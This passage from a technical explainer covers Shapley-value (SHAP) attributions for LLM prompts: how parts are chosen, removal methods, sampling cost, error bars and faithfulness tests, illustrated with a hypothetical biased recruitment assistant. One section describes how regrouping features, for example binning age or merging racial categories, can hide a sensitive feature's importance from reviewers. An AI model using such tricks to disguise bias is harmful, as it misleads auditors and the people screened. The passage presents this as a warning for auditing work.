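Splitting a part into tokens can change its total attribution. The tokens "career" and "gap" add up to 0.383, whereas the career gap got 0.333 as a single part. A chart that sums token attributions by sentence can therefore show different values from one that used sentences as parts from the start.

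### Parts that match how people think about a task

Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, argue for parts that match how people think about their work. Their method, FeatureSHAP, explains a model's output when the model writes code from a description or summarises code. GPT-4.1-mini, a small LLM, divides each description into parts, such as the program's purpose or a requirement that a search be case-sensitive. A parser, a program that recognises code's structure, divides code into its main statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes parts and, like TokenSHAP, scores how similar the new output is to the original.

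Having an LLM choose the parts adds some randomness. Vitale and colleagues ran their LLM ten times on each of the 1,140 descriptions in a standard set of coding tasks. On average, the most common division of a description came up in 86% of its runs. It came up every time for at least half of the descriptions, but in only two of the ten runs for the least consistent one. An analyst comparing two charts of the same prompt should therefore use the same division for both.

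To test the attributions, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the cases in which the model's output did not change, so the sentence should get almost no credit. When GPT-4.1-nano wrote the code, the sentence got 2.9% of the total credit from FeatureSHAP, 10.2% from TokenSHAP and 18.0% from random attributions. In a harder version, they inserted a requirement from a different coding task, which got 2.5% from FeatureSHAP and 10.7% from TokenSHAP. GPT-5-mini, which guessed the attributions from the prompt and output, gave the requirement 1.4%, not significantly different from FeatureSHAP's figure.

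The comparison with TokenSHAP isn't quite fair. FeatureSHAP removes the inserted sentence whole. Removing it from the full prompt restores the original prompt, which produces the same output as the full prompt in every case the researchers kept. TokenSHAP removes individual tokens and leaves fragments of the sentence behind, and nobody checked whether those fragments affect the output. A method could also identify irrelevant text perfectly and still rank the real requirements in the wrong order. Vitale and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient.

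The evidence that FeatureSHAP is faster and cheaper is stronger. It ran the model on about seven coalitions per coding task, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, an explanation took about 15 seconds instead of 51 and cost about 0.2 cents instead of 1.5. For code summaries, the price fell from about 0.5 cents to less than 0.02. But seven coalitions can give only a rough estimate of the Shapley values for a prompt with seven or eight parts.

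Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven people working in industry. Each person rated six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one example got a median of 3 for faithfulness. As in the MExGen survey, these ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Participants saw no token-level charts, so the survey can't show whether larger parts are more helpful. One participant worried about approving code that handled the highlighted requirements well but not the others, a mistake that someone reviewing a system for risk could easily make too.

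### Regrouping can hide a sensitive feature

A company could also choose its parts to make something look unimportant. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a similar trick on classifiers for tables of data rather than text. One model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and gave SHAP the median age of the person's range instead of the exact age. They did not change the model, but the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank dropped to fifth.

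Hwang and colleagues then used an optimisation program to search for the ranges that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. For at least 88% of people, the explanation still agreed with the model's original prediction, so a simple check of the totals would usually not have revealed the manipulation. In data about public health insurance, combining Black and White people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. They also report that age moved by as many as 20 places in some cases, but in those experiments they had retrained the model on the regrouped data.

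Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, added a useful check by measuring how much an explanation changes when the analyst reruns it. Patel trained a classifier on 1994 US census data and, without changing the classifier, rounded people's ages to three, five or ten values, using two ways of drawing the ranges. For 120 people, Patel compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for randomly altered inputs.

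SHAP's attribution to age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its normal run-to-run variation across all six conditions. LIME's changed by more than its normal variation in only two, but its results varied much more from run to run, which may have hidden a real effect, so this doesn't make LIME the safer choice.

Rounding barely changed the ranking of the features. The median correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. The fall from first place to fifth is consistent with this because it was one person's result, while Patel's figures describe the typical case. Rounding is less of a concern for a reviewer who only wants a shortlist of important features than for one who relies on the exact values.

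Both studies used tabular classifiers, and it is unclear how far their results apply to prompts. As Patel points out, rounding an age gives the model different information, so some of the change in the explanation reflects a real change in the input. Splitting "career gap" into two tokens avoids this problem because the wording of the full prompt stays the same. But the recruitment figures are made up, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it usually is. Vitale and colleagues list the choice of parts as a limitation of FeatureSHAP and leave measuring its effect to future work.

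### Text that the analyst leaves in place

A chatbot usually receives much more text than the user has just typed. Its input starts with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, and may also include earlier messages and results from tools such as web search. SHAP gives no attribution to text that stays in every coalition, however much it affects the output.

MExGen lets the analyst exclude text in this way, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that system prompts and templates are usually not relevant. Excluding them seems reasonable when the aim is to find which sentence of a news article led to a claim in a summary, but in a risk review the instructions may be the source of the problem. Suppose the recruitment assistant penalises applicants for career gaps because the company told it to "favour applicants who are likely to stay". If the analysis leaves this instruction in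 place, the chart will attribute a rejection to the career gap and won't show the instruction.

The text that stays in place also affects the attributions of the remaining parts:

| Left in place throughout | Baseline | Name | Career gap | Job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Job requirements | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | none |
| Career gap | 0.30 | 0.25 | none | 0.15 |
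| Career gap and job requirements | 0.40 | 0.30 | none | none |

The name has an effect only when the career gap is present, so its attribution nearly doubles if the gap is never removed. If only the name is removed, its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect, 0.30. Each of these figures is correct, but they answer slightly different questions. A reviewer who wants to know how this name affects people with career gaps should leave the gap in place.

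Earlier messages in a conversation are hard to remove separately because they refer to one another. If a user mentions that she is pregnant and the assistant congratulates her, deleting only her message leaves the information in the reply. The analyst can treat the message and reply as one part, or delete her message and have the assistant rewrite its later replies. Rewriting them takes longer but comes closer to what would have happened if she had never mentioned the pregnancy.

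Tool results can depend on the rest of the prompt in the same way. Suppose the recruitment assistant searches the web for the applicant's name, finds an article about a fraudster with the same name, and rejects the applicant. Treating the article as a separate part shows how much it contributed to the rejection. But if the analyst deletes the name from the application and keeps the article, the name may get very little credit for a rejection that it caused. As with a reasoning model, the analyst has to remove the name and rerun the whole system, including the search, to measure the name's full effect.

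### Deletion, masking and replacement

Deletion is the simplest way to remove a part, and FeatureSHAP, MExGen and llmSHAP all use it. Masking replaces the text with a marker such as "[removed]". This keeps the layout of a form intact, but it also reveals that something is missing. Given "Name: [removed]", an assistant might respond as if the company anonymises its applications, or as if the applicant has something to hide. Some older language models were trained to treat a special mask token as a blank, but a typical chatbot processes the marker as more text.

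Replacement swaps the part for a realistic alternative, such as another applicant's name. The prompt stays natural, and the attribution compares the original text with the alternative. Reviewers often need this comparison when they check for discrimination.

Deleting a name can't distinguish a bias against certain names from a reaction to names in general. Suppose the recruitment assistant would react to any other name as it does to this one, perhaps because it is more critical of named applicants than anonymous ones. Deletion still gives the name an attribution of 0.133. If the analyst instead replaces the name with other names, the replacement never changes the score, so the name gets zero, the career gap gets 0.45 and the job requirements get 0.15. If the assistant reacts only to this name and treats all others as though there were no name, both methods give the name 0.133.

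If only one replacement name is used, the result also depends on that name's associations, so averaging over many replacements is safer. The replacements also have to differ from the original in the attribute the reviewer is checking. For example, swapping one typically Turkish name for another won't reveal a bias against Turkish applicants.

Another language model can write replacements for the removed parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with BERT, which can fill in missing words, and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed substitute such as an empty string. A fluent replacement can also restore what the analyst removed. For example, a good model may well fill the blank in "a two-year ___ in her career" with "gap".

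### When the model reacts to the damage

Removing parts often creates inputs that the model would never receive in use. Patel gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate, which can arise when SHAP combines one person's age with another's education. With text, the result may be half a sentence or an instruction with no verb. Vitale and colleagues accept that deletion can do this and regard the problem as inherent in methods that alter the input.

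Shapley's rule makes the problem worse because it gives coalitions of every size the same total weight. For a twenty-word prompt, half of the weight in each word's attribution goes to versions missing more than half of the other words. The model's response to these versions may have little to do with its response to the full prompt.

A second recruitment assistant might give the same probabilities as the first whenever the prompt includes the job requirements, but reply that it can't assess the applicant when the requirements are missing. Its probability of writing "not recommended" would then be zero.

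| Assistant | Name | Career gap | Job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Second, which needs the job requirements | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If every real application comes with job requirements, the second assistant treats every applicant exactly as the first does. Yet the second chart shows the job requirements as the main reason for the rejection, with twice the attribution of the career gap. Most of that attribution arises because the assistant can't assess an applicant without them. If the analyst leaves the job requirements in place, the charts for the two assistants match, with 0.15 attributed to the name and 0.35 to the gap.

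A sensible policy is to keep the parts the system always receives and remove the others in ways that could happen in practice. For example, an applicant can leave an optional field blank or omit a sentence from a cover letter, and a search can return fewer passages. Using larger parts, such as whole sentences, helps because a letter missing one sentence usually still reads like a letter. The analyst should also read some replies to the altered prompts. If many ask for missing information or comment on garbled text, the attributions partly reflect how the model reacts to damaged prompts.

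It's unclear whether better models reduce this problem. They can often recover the meaning of a sentence with several words missing, which should make their responses to damaged prompts more normal. But they may also be better at detecting the damage, and more likely to respond by pointing it out instead of answering.

### Images

Many LLMs also accept images, and the analyst can switch regions of a picture on and off in the same way. Dividing the picture into a grid of squares is easy, but the squares cut across objects, so the attribution for one face may be split among six squares. Using a second model to outline the objects makes the chart more readable, but any object that model misses becomes part of the background and gets no attribution of its own.

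The analyst can black out a region of an image, blur it or fill it in to match its surroundings. Suppose the job applications include photographs, and a reviewer suspects that the assistant penalises women who wear headscarves. Blacking out the headscarf makes the photograph look censored, and the assistant may react to that. An edited photograph of the same woman with her hair uncovered is a better comparison, provided the editing doesn't change her face, clothes or background.

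## Computing the values and measuring their uncertainty

Exact Shapley values need a score for every coalition, and each added part doubles the number of coalitions. If the replies vary and the analyst wants 100 of them for each coalition, the analysis needs 100 times as many calls to the model.

| Parts | Coalitions | Calls if the program reuses no scores | Calls at 100 replies per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
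| 3 | 8 | 24 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million | about 105 million |

A simple program calls the model every time a score appears in the formula. With three parts, each score appears three times. For instance, the program uses the score for name and gap when it adds the name to the gap, the gap to the name, and the job requirements to both. Storing each score and reusing it (caching) cuts the number of calls for n parts from n × 2^n to 2^n.

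Caching also helps when the analyst can score only some of the coalitions. *SkillShapley* (2026) values the steps in written instructions for LLM agents and picks coalitions that differ by one step from others it has scored. In a test with ten steps, 99 coalitions gave 206 usable differences. Adding the steps in random orders gave 130 differences from the same number of coalitions, and only 115 of those were distinct.

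### Sampling random orders

With many more than ten parts, analysts usually have to estimate the values. Permutation sampling does this by averaging over a random sample of the possible orders. With twenty parts, each order takes 21 calls to the model.

In the recruitment example, the name adds between 0.00 and 0.30 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.137. If the coalition scores are exact, the average over four random orders has a 95% margin of error of 0.13, about as large as the name's value of 0.133. With 100 random orders, the margin falls to 0.03. (With only six possible orders, nobody would sample them here, but the arithmetic is the same for longer prompts.)

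Running each order backwards as well is an easy way to improve the estimate. A part that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so large and small contributions tend to balance. In the recruitment example, the three such pairs give the name average contributions of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. Their standard deviation is 0.024, compared with 0.097 for the average of two unrelated orders. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides a batch's energy use among its requests, uses 50 to 150 of these pairs for batches of 16 or more.

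Some studies use far fewer orders. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) explains how LLMs classify financial records and uses the SHAP library's permutation method with four orders per case. For a loan dataset with 21 features, each order requires 22 scores, and each score is an average over five sets of substitute values for the absent features. That comes to about 440 calls per case, which the paper describes as a fivefold saving. Four orders may be enough to find patterns across a dataset, but they provide weak support for a chart about one applicant.

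### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the attributions together with a regression. It looks for the simple sum that best predicts the coalition scores:

$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

An ordinary regression would treat all coalitions alike, and the result would not generally be the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives exactly the Shapley values if it includes every coalition and weights each one by

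$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $n$ is the number of parts. The weight is infinite for the empty prompt and the full prompt, so the formula has to match those two scores exactly. In the recruitment example, this sets $\phi_0$ to 0.10 and makes the three attributions add up to 0.60.

The other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, which makes the regression easy to solve by hand. Adding the name to an empty prompt raises the score by 0.00, and removing it from the full prompt lowers the score by 0.30, for an average of 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the career gap and 0.15 for the job requirements. These averages add up to 0.65, which is 0.05 too much, so the regression subtracts a third of the excess from each. The results are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.133, which match the values from the table of orders.

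For longer prompts, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. In a prompt with twenty parts, the 40 coalitions that contain either one part or nineteen carry 30% of the total weight, so the analyst can run all of them and sample from the rest.

Lundberg and Lee reported that Kernel SHAP needs fewer model calls than sampling for similar accuracy. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) found something similar on small text models for which it could compute exact SHAP values. With 1,000 samples per text, Kernel SHAP's median errors were 0.05 to 0.10 across four collections of texts, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the SHAP library's sampling method. But Kernel SHAP was slower, taking 3 to 20 seconds per text compared with 0.4 to 1.6 for the sampling method.

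A reviewer can't check the accuracy of such an estimate by adding up the attributions. Kernel SHAP forces them to add up to the right number whether it samples ten coalitions or a million, and permutation sampling does too if it reuses its scores.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, checked Kernel SHAP's estimates more directly, using LLMs that answer questions from retrieved documents. Five documents form only 32 coalitions, so they could compare the estimates with the exact values. They held the reply fixed by teacher forcing. They also tried to refine the estimates by pairing each coalition with its opposite (the documents it leaves out) and by averaging many regressions on different subsets of the stored results.

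The two refinements together came closest to the exact values, but pairing alone gave the values that changed least over ten repetitions. A reviewer who gets the same chart twice therefore knows that the method is stable, but not whether its values are accurate.

Randl and colleagues suggest a budget of ten calls per part, or all the coalitions if that takes fewer calls. This rule starts to save calls at six parts (60 instead of 64), and at ten parts it needs 100 instead of 1,024. It seems a reasonable starting point, but the comparison of errors used five documents, and with five the rule would run all the coalitions.

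Even a small number of samples per prompt can require many model calls in total. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect five LLMs. It sampled 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, and with two follow-up studies the total came to about 1,425,000 calls. The paper says this was precise enough to detect the adjectives with large effects, which is plausible because it could pool results across the 285 questions. Someone explaining a single reply would have only 200 scores to estimate 100 attributions.

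### Shortcuts for long documents

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) speeds up permutation sampling for prompts with thousands of tokens. It first computes values for whole documents, then for the sentences in documents that score above a threshold, and finally for the words in high-scoring sentences. Like MExGen, it can therefore miss a document whose sentences have large but opposite effects.

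They also save time generating replies. Many shortened prompts produce a reply that has already come up, and the model can check a known reply in one pass instead of writing it token by token. If no known reply fits, the model writes a new one as usual, so the results don't change.

| Model | Plain permutation sampling | Skipping low-scoring text | Also checking known replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |
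| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes | 10 minutes |

These times are for explaining one answer based on ten documents, with 100 random orders on one high-end graphics processor. Most of the saving comes from skipping text, the step that can lose information. For a third model, which encodes each document separately, storing the encoded documents cut the time for document-level explanations from over five minutes to under nine seconds. An analyst who can use a model only through a company's interface can still skip text but can't change how the model runs.

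The values also differ from ordinary Shapley values because Enouen and colleagues count only increases in an answer's probability. A sentence that makes "not recommended" less likely gets no negative attribution for that verdict. This hardly matters for a search tool, but a reviewer of the recruitment assistant would want to see which sentences helped the applicant.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the LLM with a simpler nearest-neighbour predictor. It stores each token in the context with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the reply, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text before that token and checks whether the same token follows them. Computing this predictor's exact Shapley values takes at most on the order of n² steps for n tokens. In the version tested, which uses only the nearest passage,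 the number of steps grows in proportion to n.

On 1,319 questions with answers taken from several passages, the method picked the right passage for over 91% of the marked words with each of three LLMs. Its Shapley values are exact for the nearest-neighbour predictor, but the LLM may have used the context differently.

One test removed the highest-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how much less likely the LLM's summary became. For Llama-3, the summary's log-probability fell by 1.01 when the scores came from TokenShapley and by 1.38 when they came from ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to the LLM's responses to 64 shortened prompts. ContextCite had an advantage because it fits its formula to the same quantity that the test measures. Still, that quantity is the LLM's own behaviour, which a risk reviewer usually wants explained.

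TokenShapley suits replies that repeat names, dates and figures from the context, but it is no use for explaining a judgement. When the recruitment assistant answers "not recommended", those words appear nowhere in the application, so no stored token can match them and every part of the prompt gets an attribution of zero.

### When the same prompt gives different replies

A SHAP estimate can be wrong because the analyst ran only some of the coalitions, or because the model would have replied differently on another run. Only the choice of coalitions adds error when the score is the log-probability of a fixed reply. If the analyst instead samples verdicts and runs all eight of the recruitment assistant's coalitions, all the error comes from variation in the replies.

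*Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (Heese, Mücke and colleagues, 2023) shows how to separate the variance due to sampling coalitions from the variance due to random verdicts. Suppose an analyst draws a random coalition without the name, gets one verdict, then adds the name and gets another. The name's effect differs between coalitions, which contributes 0.019 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the difference between the two verdicts. The randomness of the verdicts contributes 0.34, about eighteen times as much. In the paper's numerical test with twelve features and artificial noise, the variance from noise could exceed the variance from sampling coalitions by up to six orders of magnitude.

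When replies vary this much, choosing coalitions more cleverly helps little. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) compared estimators while adding increasing noise to the scores. An estimator that uses decision trees did best, often by several orders of magnitude, but its advantage was greatest when the noise was small.

Naudot and colleagues examined how random replies affect Shapley's conditions. They compared four variants of their method, llmSHAP:

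| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with a new reply for every difference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values with one stored reply per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for new replies are weaker guarantees than they seem, because Naudot and colleagues apply symmetry and the null-player condition to the scores the analyst observes, not to the model's underlying probabilities. When replies are random, a part that has no effect on the model's probabilities will often appear to change a score and so get some credit by chance.

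Efficiency fails for new replies because the scores no longer cancel. If an analyst adds the name, then the gap, then the job requirements, the three changes are

$$[v(N)-v(\varnothing)] + [v(NG)-v(N)] + [v(NGJ)-v(NG)]$$

If $v(N)$ and $v(NG)$ each have the same value in both places, they cancel, leaving the full prompt's score minus the baseline. If the analyst runs the name-only prompt twice and gets "not recommended" only once, the two values of $v(N)$ are 1 and 0, and the sum is off by one.

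Storing one reply per coalition makes the attributions add up but hides how much the replies vary. If the assistant writes "not recommended" only for the full prompt, each part gets 1/3. In another run, it might write "not recommended" only when it sees the name and gap without the job requirements. The name and gap would then each get 1/6, and the job requirements −1/3. Both charts add up exactly, but neither is close to the true values. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the system look less random than it is.

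It is better to collect many replies for each coalition, average them once, and use that average wherever the coalition appears, as Heese and colleagues' estimator does. The averages then cancel just as single stored replies do, so the attributions add up to the measured average for the full prompt minus the measured average for the empty one. Naudot and colleagues write that repeated sampling doesn't restore efficiency, which is true if the analyst draws a new set of replies for every difference.

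### Sliding windows

The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time. With ten parts and a window of three, it starts with parts 1 to 3 while the other seven stay in the prompt, then moves to parts 2 to 4, and so on. It then averages each part's values over the windows that contain it. This takes at most 64 calls instead of 1,024.

Naudot and colleagues use an example with four parts, a to d, to show that this breaks efficiency and symmetry. The score is 1 for {a, b}, 1 for {b, c}, 2 for all four parts, and 0 for every other coalition. Parts a and c add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, so they should get equal credit.

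| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Window of two, other parts present | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| Window of two, other parts absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.25 |

The paper prints the values in the last row, but its algorithm keeps the parts outside the window in the prompt, which gives the values in the row above. Both rows lead to the same conclusion, because a and c differ in each and neither row sums to 2.

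In the recruitment example, a window of two gives the name a value of 0.15 if the prompt lists the name, the gap and the job requirements in that order. If the job requirements come between the name and the gap, the name gets 0.25, even if the assistant's probabilities stay the same. The name and gap no longer share a window, so the gap is always present when the method tests the name. A sliding window is therefore risky when parts at opposite ends of a prompt work together, as an instruction at the top and a request at the bottom often do.

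Naudot and colleagues also tested the variants on GPT-4.1-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, with lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. They used the version with new replies as the standard and measured how closely the others agreed with it. The version with stored replies agreed most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the version with a window of three fell in between. Running times grew exponentially for the two full Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two.

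These results are a useful guide to how much computation the methods need. They are a weaker test of accuracy because the standard was itself a noisy estimate built from single replies, so a method could differ from it by being closer to the truth.

### The error bar

If the analyst runs every coalition, the error from sampling verdicts is easy to calculate. With $r$ independent replies per coalition, the variance of part $i$'s attribution is

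$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_S c_i(S)^2\, p_S(1-p_S)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability of "not recommended" for coalition $S$, and $c_i(S)$ is the signed weight on that coalition's score in the Shapley formula. For the name, the weight's absolute value is 1/3 for the empty prompt, the name alone, the gap and job requirements together, and the full prompt, and 1/6 for the other four coalitions.

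The first group contributes (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.21)/9 = 0.070 to the sum, and the second contributes (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/36 = 0.022. With ten replies per coalition, the variance is 0.092/10 = 0.0092 and the standard deviation is 0.096. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.19, each way.

| Replies per coalition | Total calls | Name | Career gap minus name |
|---|---|---|---|
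| 10 | 80 | 0.133 ± 0.19 | 0.20 ± 0.26 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.133 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.133 ± 0.02 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |

With ten replies, the interval for the name runs from about −0.05 to 0.32, so the analyst can't tell whether the name matters, but 100 replies are enough to show that it does. Collecting ten times as many replies narrows the interval only by a factor of about three, because the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of replies.

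A reviewer interested only in the name could instead use the 800 calls to run the full prompt 400 times and the prompt without the name 400 times. This gives a leave-one-out effect of 0.30 ± 0.07. The margin of error is about the same as for the Shapley value, but the effect is more than twice as large.

In practice the analyst doesn't know the true probabilities and has to put the observed shares into the formula. This works poorly with few replies. Ten replies to the empty prompt have a 35% chance of containing no "not recommended", and the formula would then assign no uncertainty to that score of zero. The problem is worse on a logarithmic scale because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

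The interval also assumes that the errors average out. If a judge LLM rates the replies and misreads garbled ones more often, it will make more mistakes on coalitions that produce more garbled replies. Heese and colleagues show that such errors shift the Shapley values, so collecting more replies narrows the interval around a wrong value.

*MaxShapley* (2025) uses an LLM judge to break the original answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then calculates the coalition scores from those ratings. This should be steadier than having a judge rate a new answer for every coalition. But the attributions then describe how well the sources support the answer, which may differ from how much they influenced it.

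### A procedure for rerunning an explanation

Another analyst should be able to repeat the calculation and get a compatible result. The following steps make that possible:

1. Use a fixed version of the model. A general product name may point to a different model next month. If the provider offers nothing more specific, do all the runs close together and record the dates.
2. Write down the full prompt, the division into parts, the removal rule, the output score, and the settings for temperature and reasoning. Record how the program chose the coalitions and how many replies it collected. If a judge rates the replies, record its version and instructions as well.
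3. Run the coalitions in shuffled order. If the provider changes something halfway through, the change will then affect all the coalitions and won't look like the effect of one part.
4. Save every reply, compute one average per coalition, and reuse it throughout. Give an interval for each attribution.
5. Repeat the whole calculation with new replies and, if the analyst sampled coalitions, with new ones. The spread between repetitions includes both sources of error.

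The energy study similarly measured all 255 non-empty coalitions twice for batches of eight requests, and used the difference between the two sets of Shapley values as its noise level. This overstates the error of a single run by a factor of about 1.4 on average, because two noisy results differ from each other more than either differs from the true value.

The analyst should rank one part above another only if the interval for the difference between their attributions excludes zero. The analyst should calculate this interval directly, because both attributions use the same replies and their errors are therefore correlated. In the recruitment example, the career gap's attribution exceeds the name's by 0.20 ± 0.08 with 100 replies per coalition, which supports ranking it higher. With ten replies per coalition, the difference is 0.20 ± 0.26, so the ranking is not reliable.

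The name and the job requirements have exactly the same Shapley value, so their order will vary from run to run however many replies the analyst collects, and they should share second place. A chart with many parts needs extra caution because about one in twenty parts with no effect will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. If a surprising word stands out in a chart of 200 tokens, the analyst should test it again with new replies before anyone acts on the result.

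## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An analyst can follow every step of that procedure, get the same values each time, and still produce a chart that misrepresents the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, whereas plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person.

Suppose a chart attributes the assistant's rejection entirely to the career gap. A recruiter would probably find that plausible, but the chart would be unfaithful because the name also affects the assistant's decision. Now suppose another assistant rejects people who write dates in the American format. A chart with the date format at the top would look absurd, but it would be faithful and much more useful to a reviewer than the first chart.

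*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfaithful explanations are a problem for all kinds of models, but a worse one for language models because of their size and complexity. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary legal decision look principled. To detect an unfaithful explanation, the analyst has to change the input and see whether the model responds as the chart implies, because asking people whether the chart looks right can't reveal this.

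### Removing the top-ranked parts, or keeping only those

The two most common tests go by the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the analyst removes the top-ranked parts and measures how far the score falls. For sufficiency, the analyst keeps only those parts and measures how far the score is from the original. If $F$ is the full prompt and $T$ is the set of top-ranked parts, then

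$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(F) - v(F \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(F) - v(T)$$

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency. Both numbers need a baseline because removing almost anything from a prompt can change the score. The usual baseline is parts chosen at random, preferably of about the same length.

| Parts ranked at the top | Fall when they are removed | Gap when only they remain |
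|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Name | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Job requirements | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| One part at random (average) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Career gap and name | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Career gap and job requirements | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Name and job requirements | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two parts at random (average) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In the recruitment example, SHAP ranks the career gap first, and this ranking passes both tests. Removing the gap lowers the score by 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a random part. Keeping only the gap leaves a difference of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for a random part. A ranking fails if it does no better than random. One prompt is weak evidence because a random ranking of three parts puts the gap first a third of the time, so the analyst should average the results over many prompts.

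The removal test ranks the job requirements second, because the name has no effect once the gap has gone, but the retention test ranks the name second, because it has a large effect alongside the gap. A company that reported only the removal test could therefore get a better result from a chart that understated the name's effect.

The analyst should also compare SHAP's ranking with a leave-one-out ranking, which takes fewer model runs. If the test removes only one part of the input, no ranking can do better than leave-one-out, because the test measures the same drop in score that leave-one-out ranks by. SHAP can do better when the test removes several parts, because it accounts for interactions between them. If it doesn't, its extra runs have done little to find the important parts.

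These tests work best with new replies. If "not recommended" happened to be unusually rare in the original replies without the gap, the gap will rank too high, and reusing those replies will also exaggerate how much "not recommended" falls when the analyst removes the gap.

A more demanding test uses the attributions to predict the score for other coalitions. For the name and job requirements together, the prediction is 0.10 + 0.133 + 0.133, or 0.37, but the actual score is 0.20. The predictions for all six coalitions between the empty and full prompts are too high, by 0.03 to 0.17, because a simple sum can't represent effects that appear only in combination. These are exact Shapley values, so the errors can't come from sampling. The predictions still put the six coalitions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect).

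### When the test damages the prompt too

SHAP values partly reflect how the model responds to prompts damaged by removing text, and a deletion test damages prompts in the same way. An unfaithful explanation can therefore pass the test because both methods are subject to the same error.

The second recruitment assistant, which can't assess anyone without the job requirements, is an example. SHAP ranks the job requirements first. Removing them lowers the probability of "not recommended" from 0.70 to zero, while removing the gap lowers it by 0.50. Keeping only the job requirements also produces a score closer to the original than keeping only the gap does. The SHAP chart passes both tests, although no real application lacks job requirements.

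Comparison with random deletions helps when deleting any text would disturb the model equally, but this assistant reacts specifically to losing the job requirements, which SHAP ranked first. A better check is to replace the requirements with those of a similar job. If the score barely moves, the large attribution came mostly from the assistant's reaction to missing requirements.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies this approach to language models that write text one token at a time. It uses another model to rewrite the important parts of an input so that it still reads naturally. The findings about which attribution methods worked were consistent across different rewriting models, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. They also differed between models trained for one dataset and general instruction-following models. A method's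 success on a small classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a chatbot.

### Planting a cue

An analyst rarely knows what a model's output really depends on, but can arrange a case where the answer is known. For example, the analyst could add an instruction to the recruitment prompt to reject anyone whose reference number ends in 7, and give some applicants such a number. The test then has three steps:

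1. Run each prompt with and without the cue, and keep only the prompts where the cue changes the verdict. If the assistant ignores the instruction, the chart should ignore it too.
2. Compute the attributions without treating the cue specially.
3. Count how often the cue comes out on top. In this example, both the instruction and the reference number should be there, because neither works alone.

The method passes if it ranks the cue at the top in nearly every prompt, and fails if it often ranks ordinary text above a cue that changed the verdict. The analyst can also insert an irrelevant sentence, as in the FeatureSHAP experiment, and check that the method gives it almost no credit.

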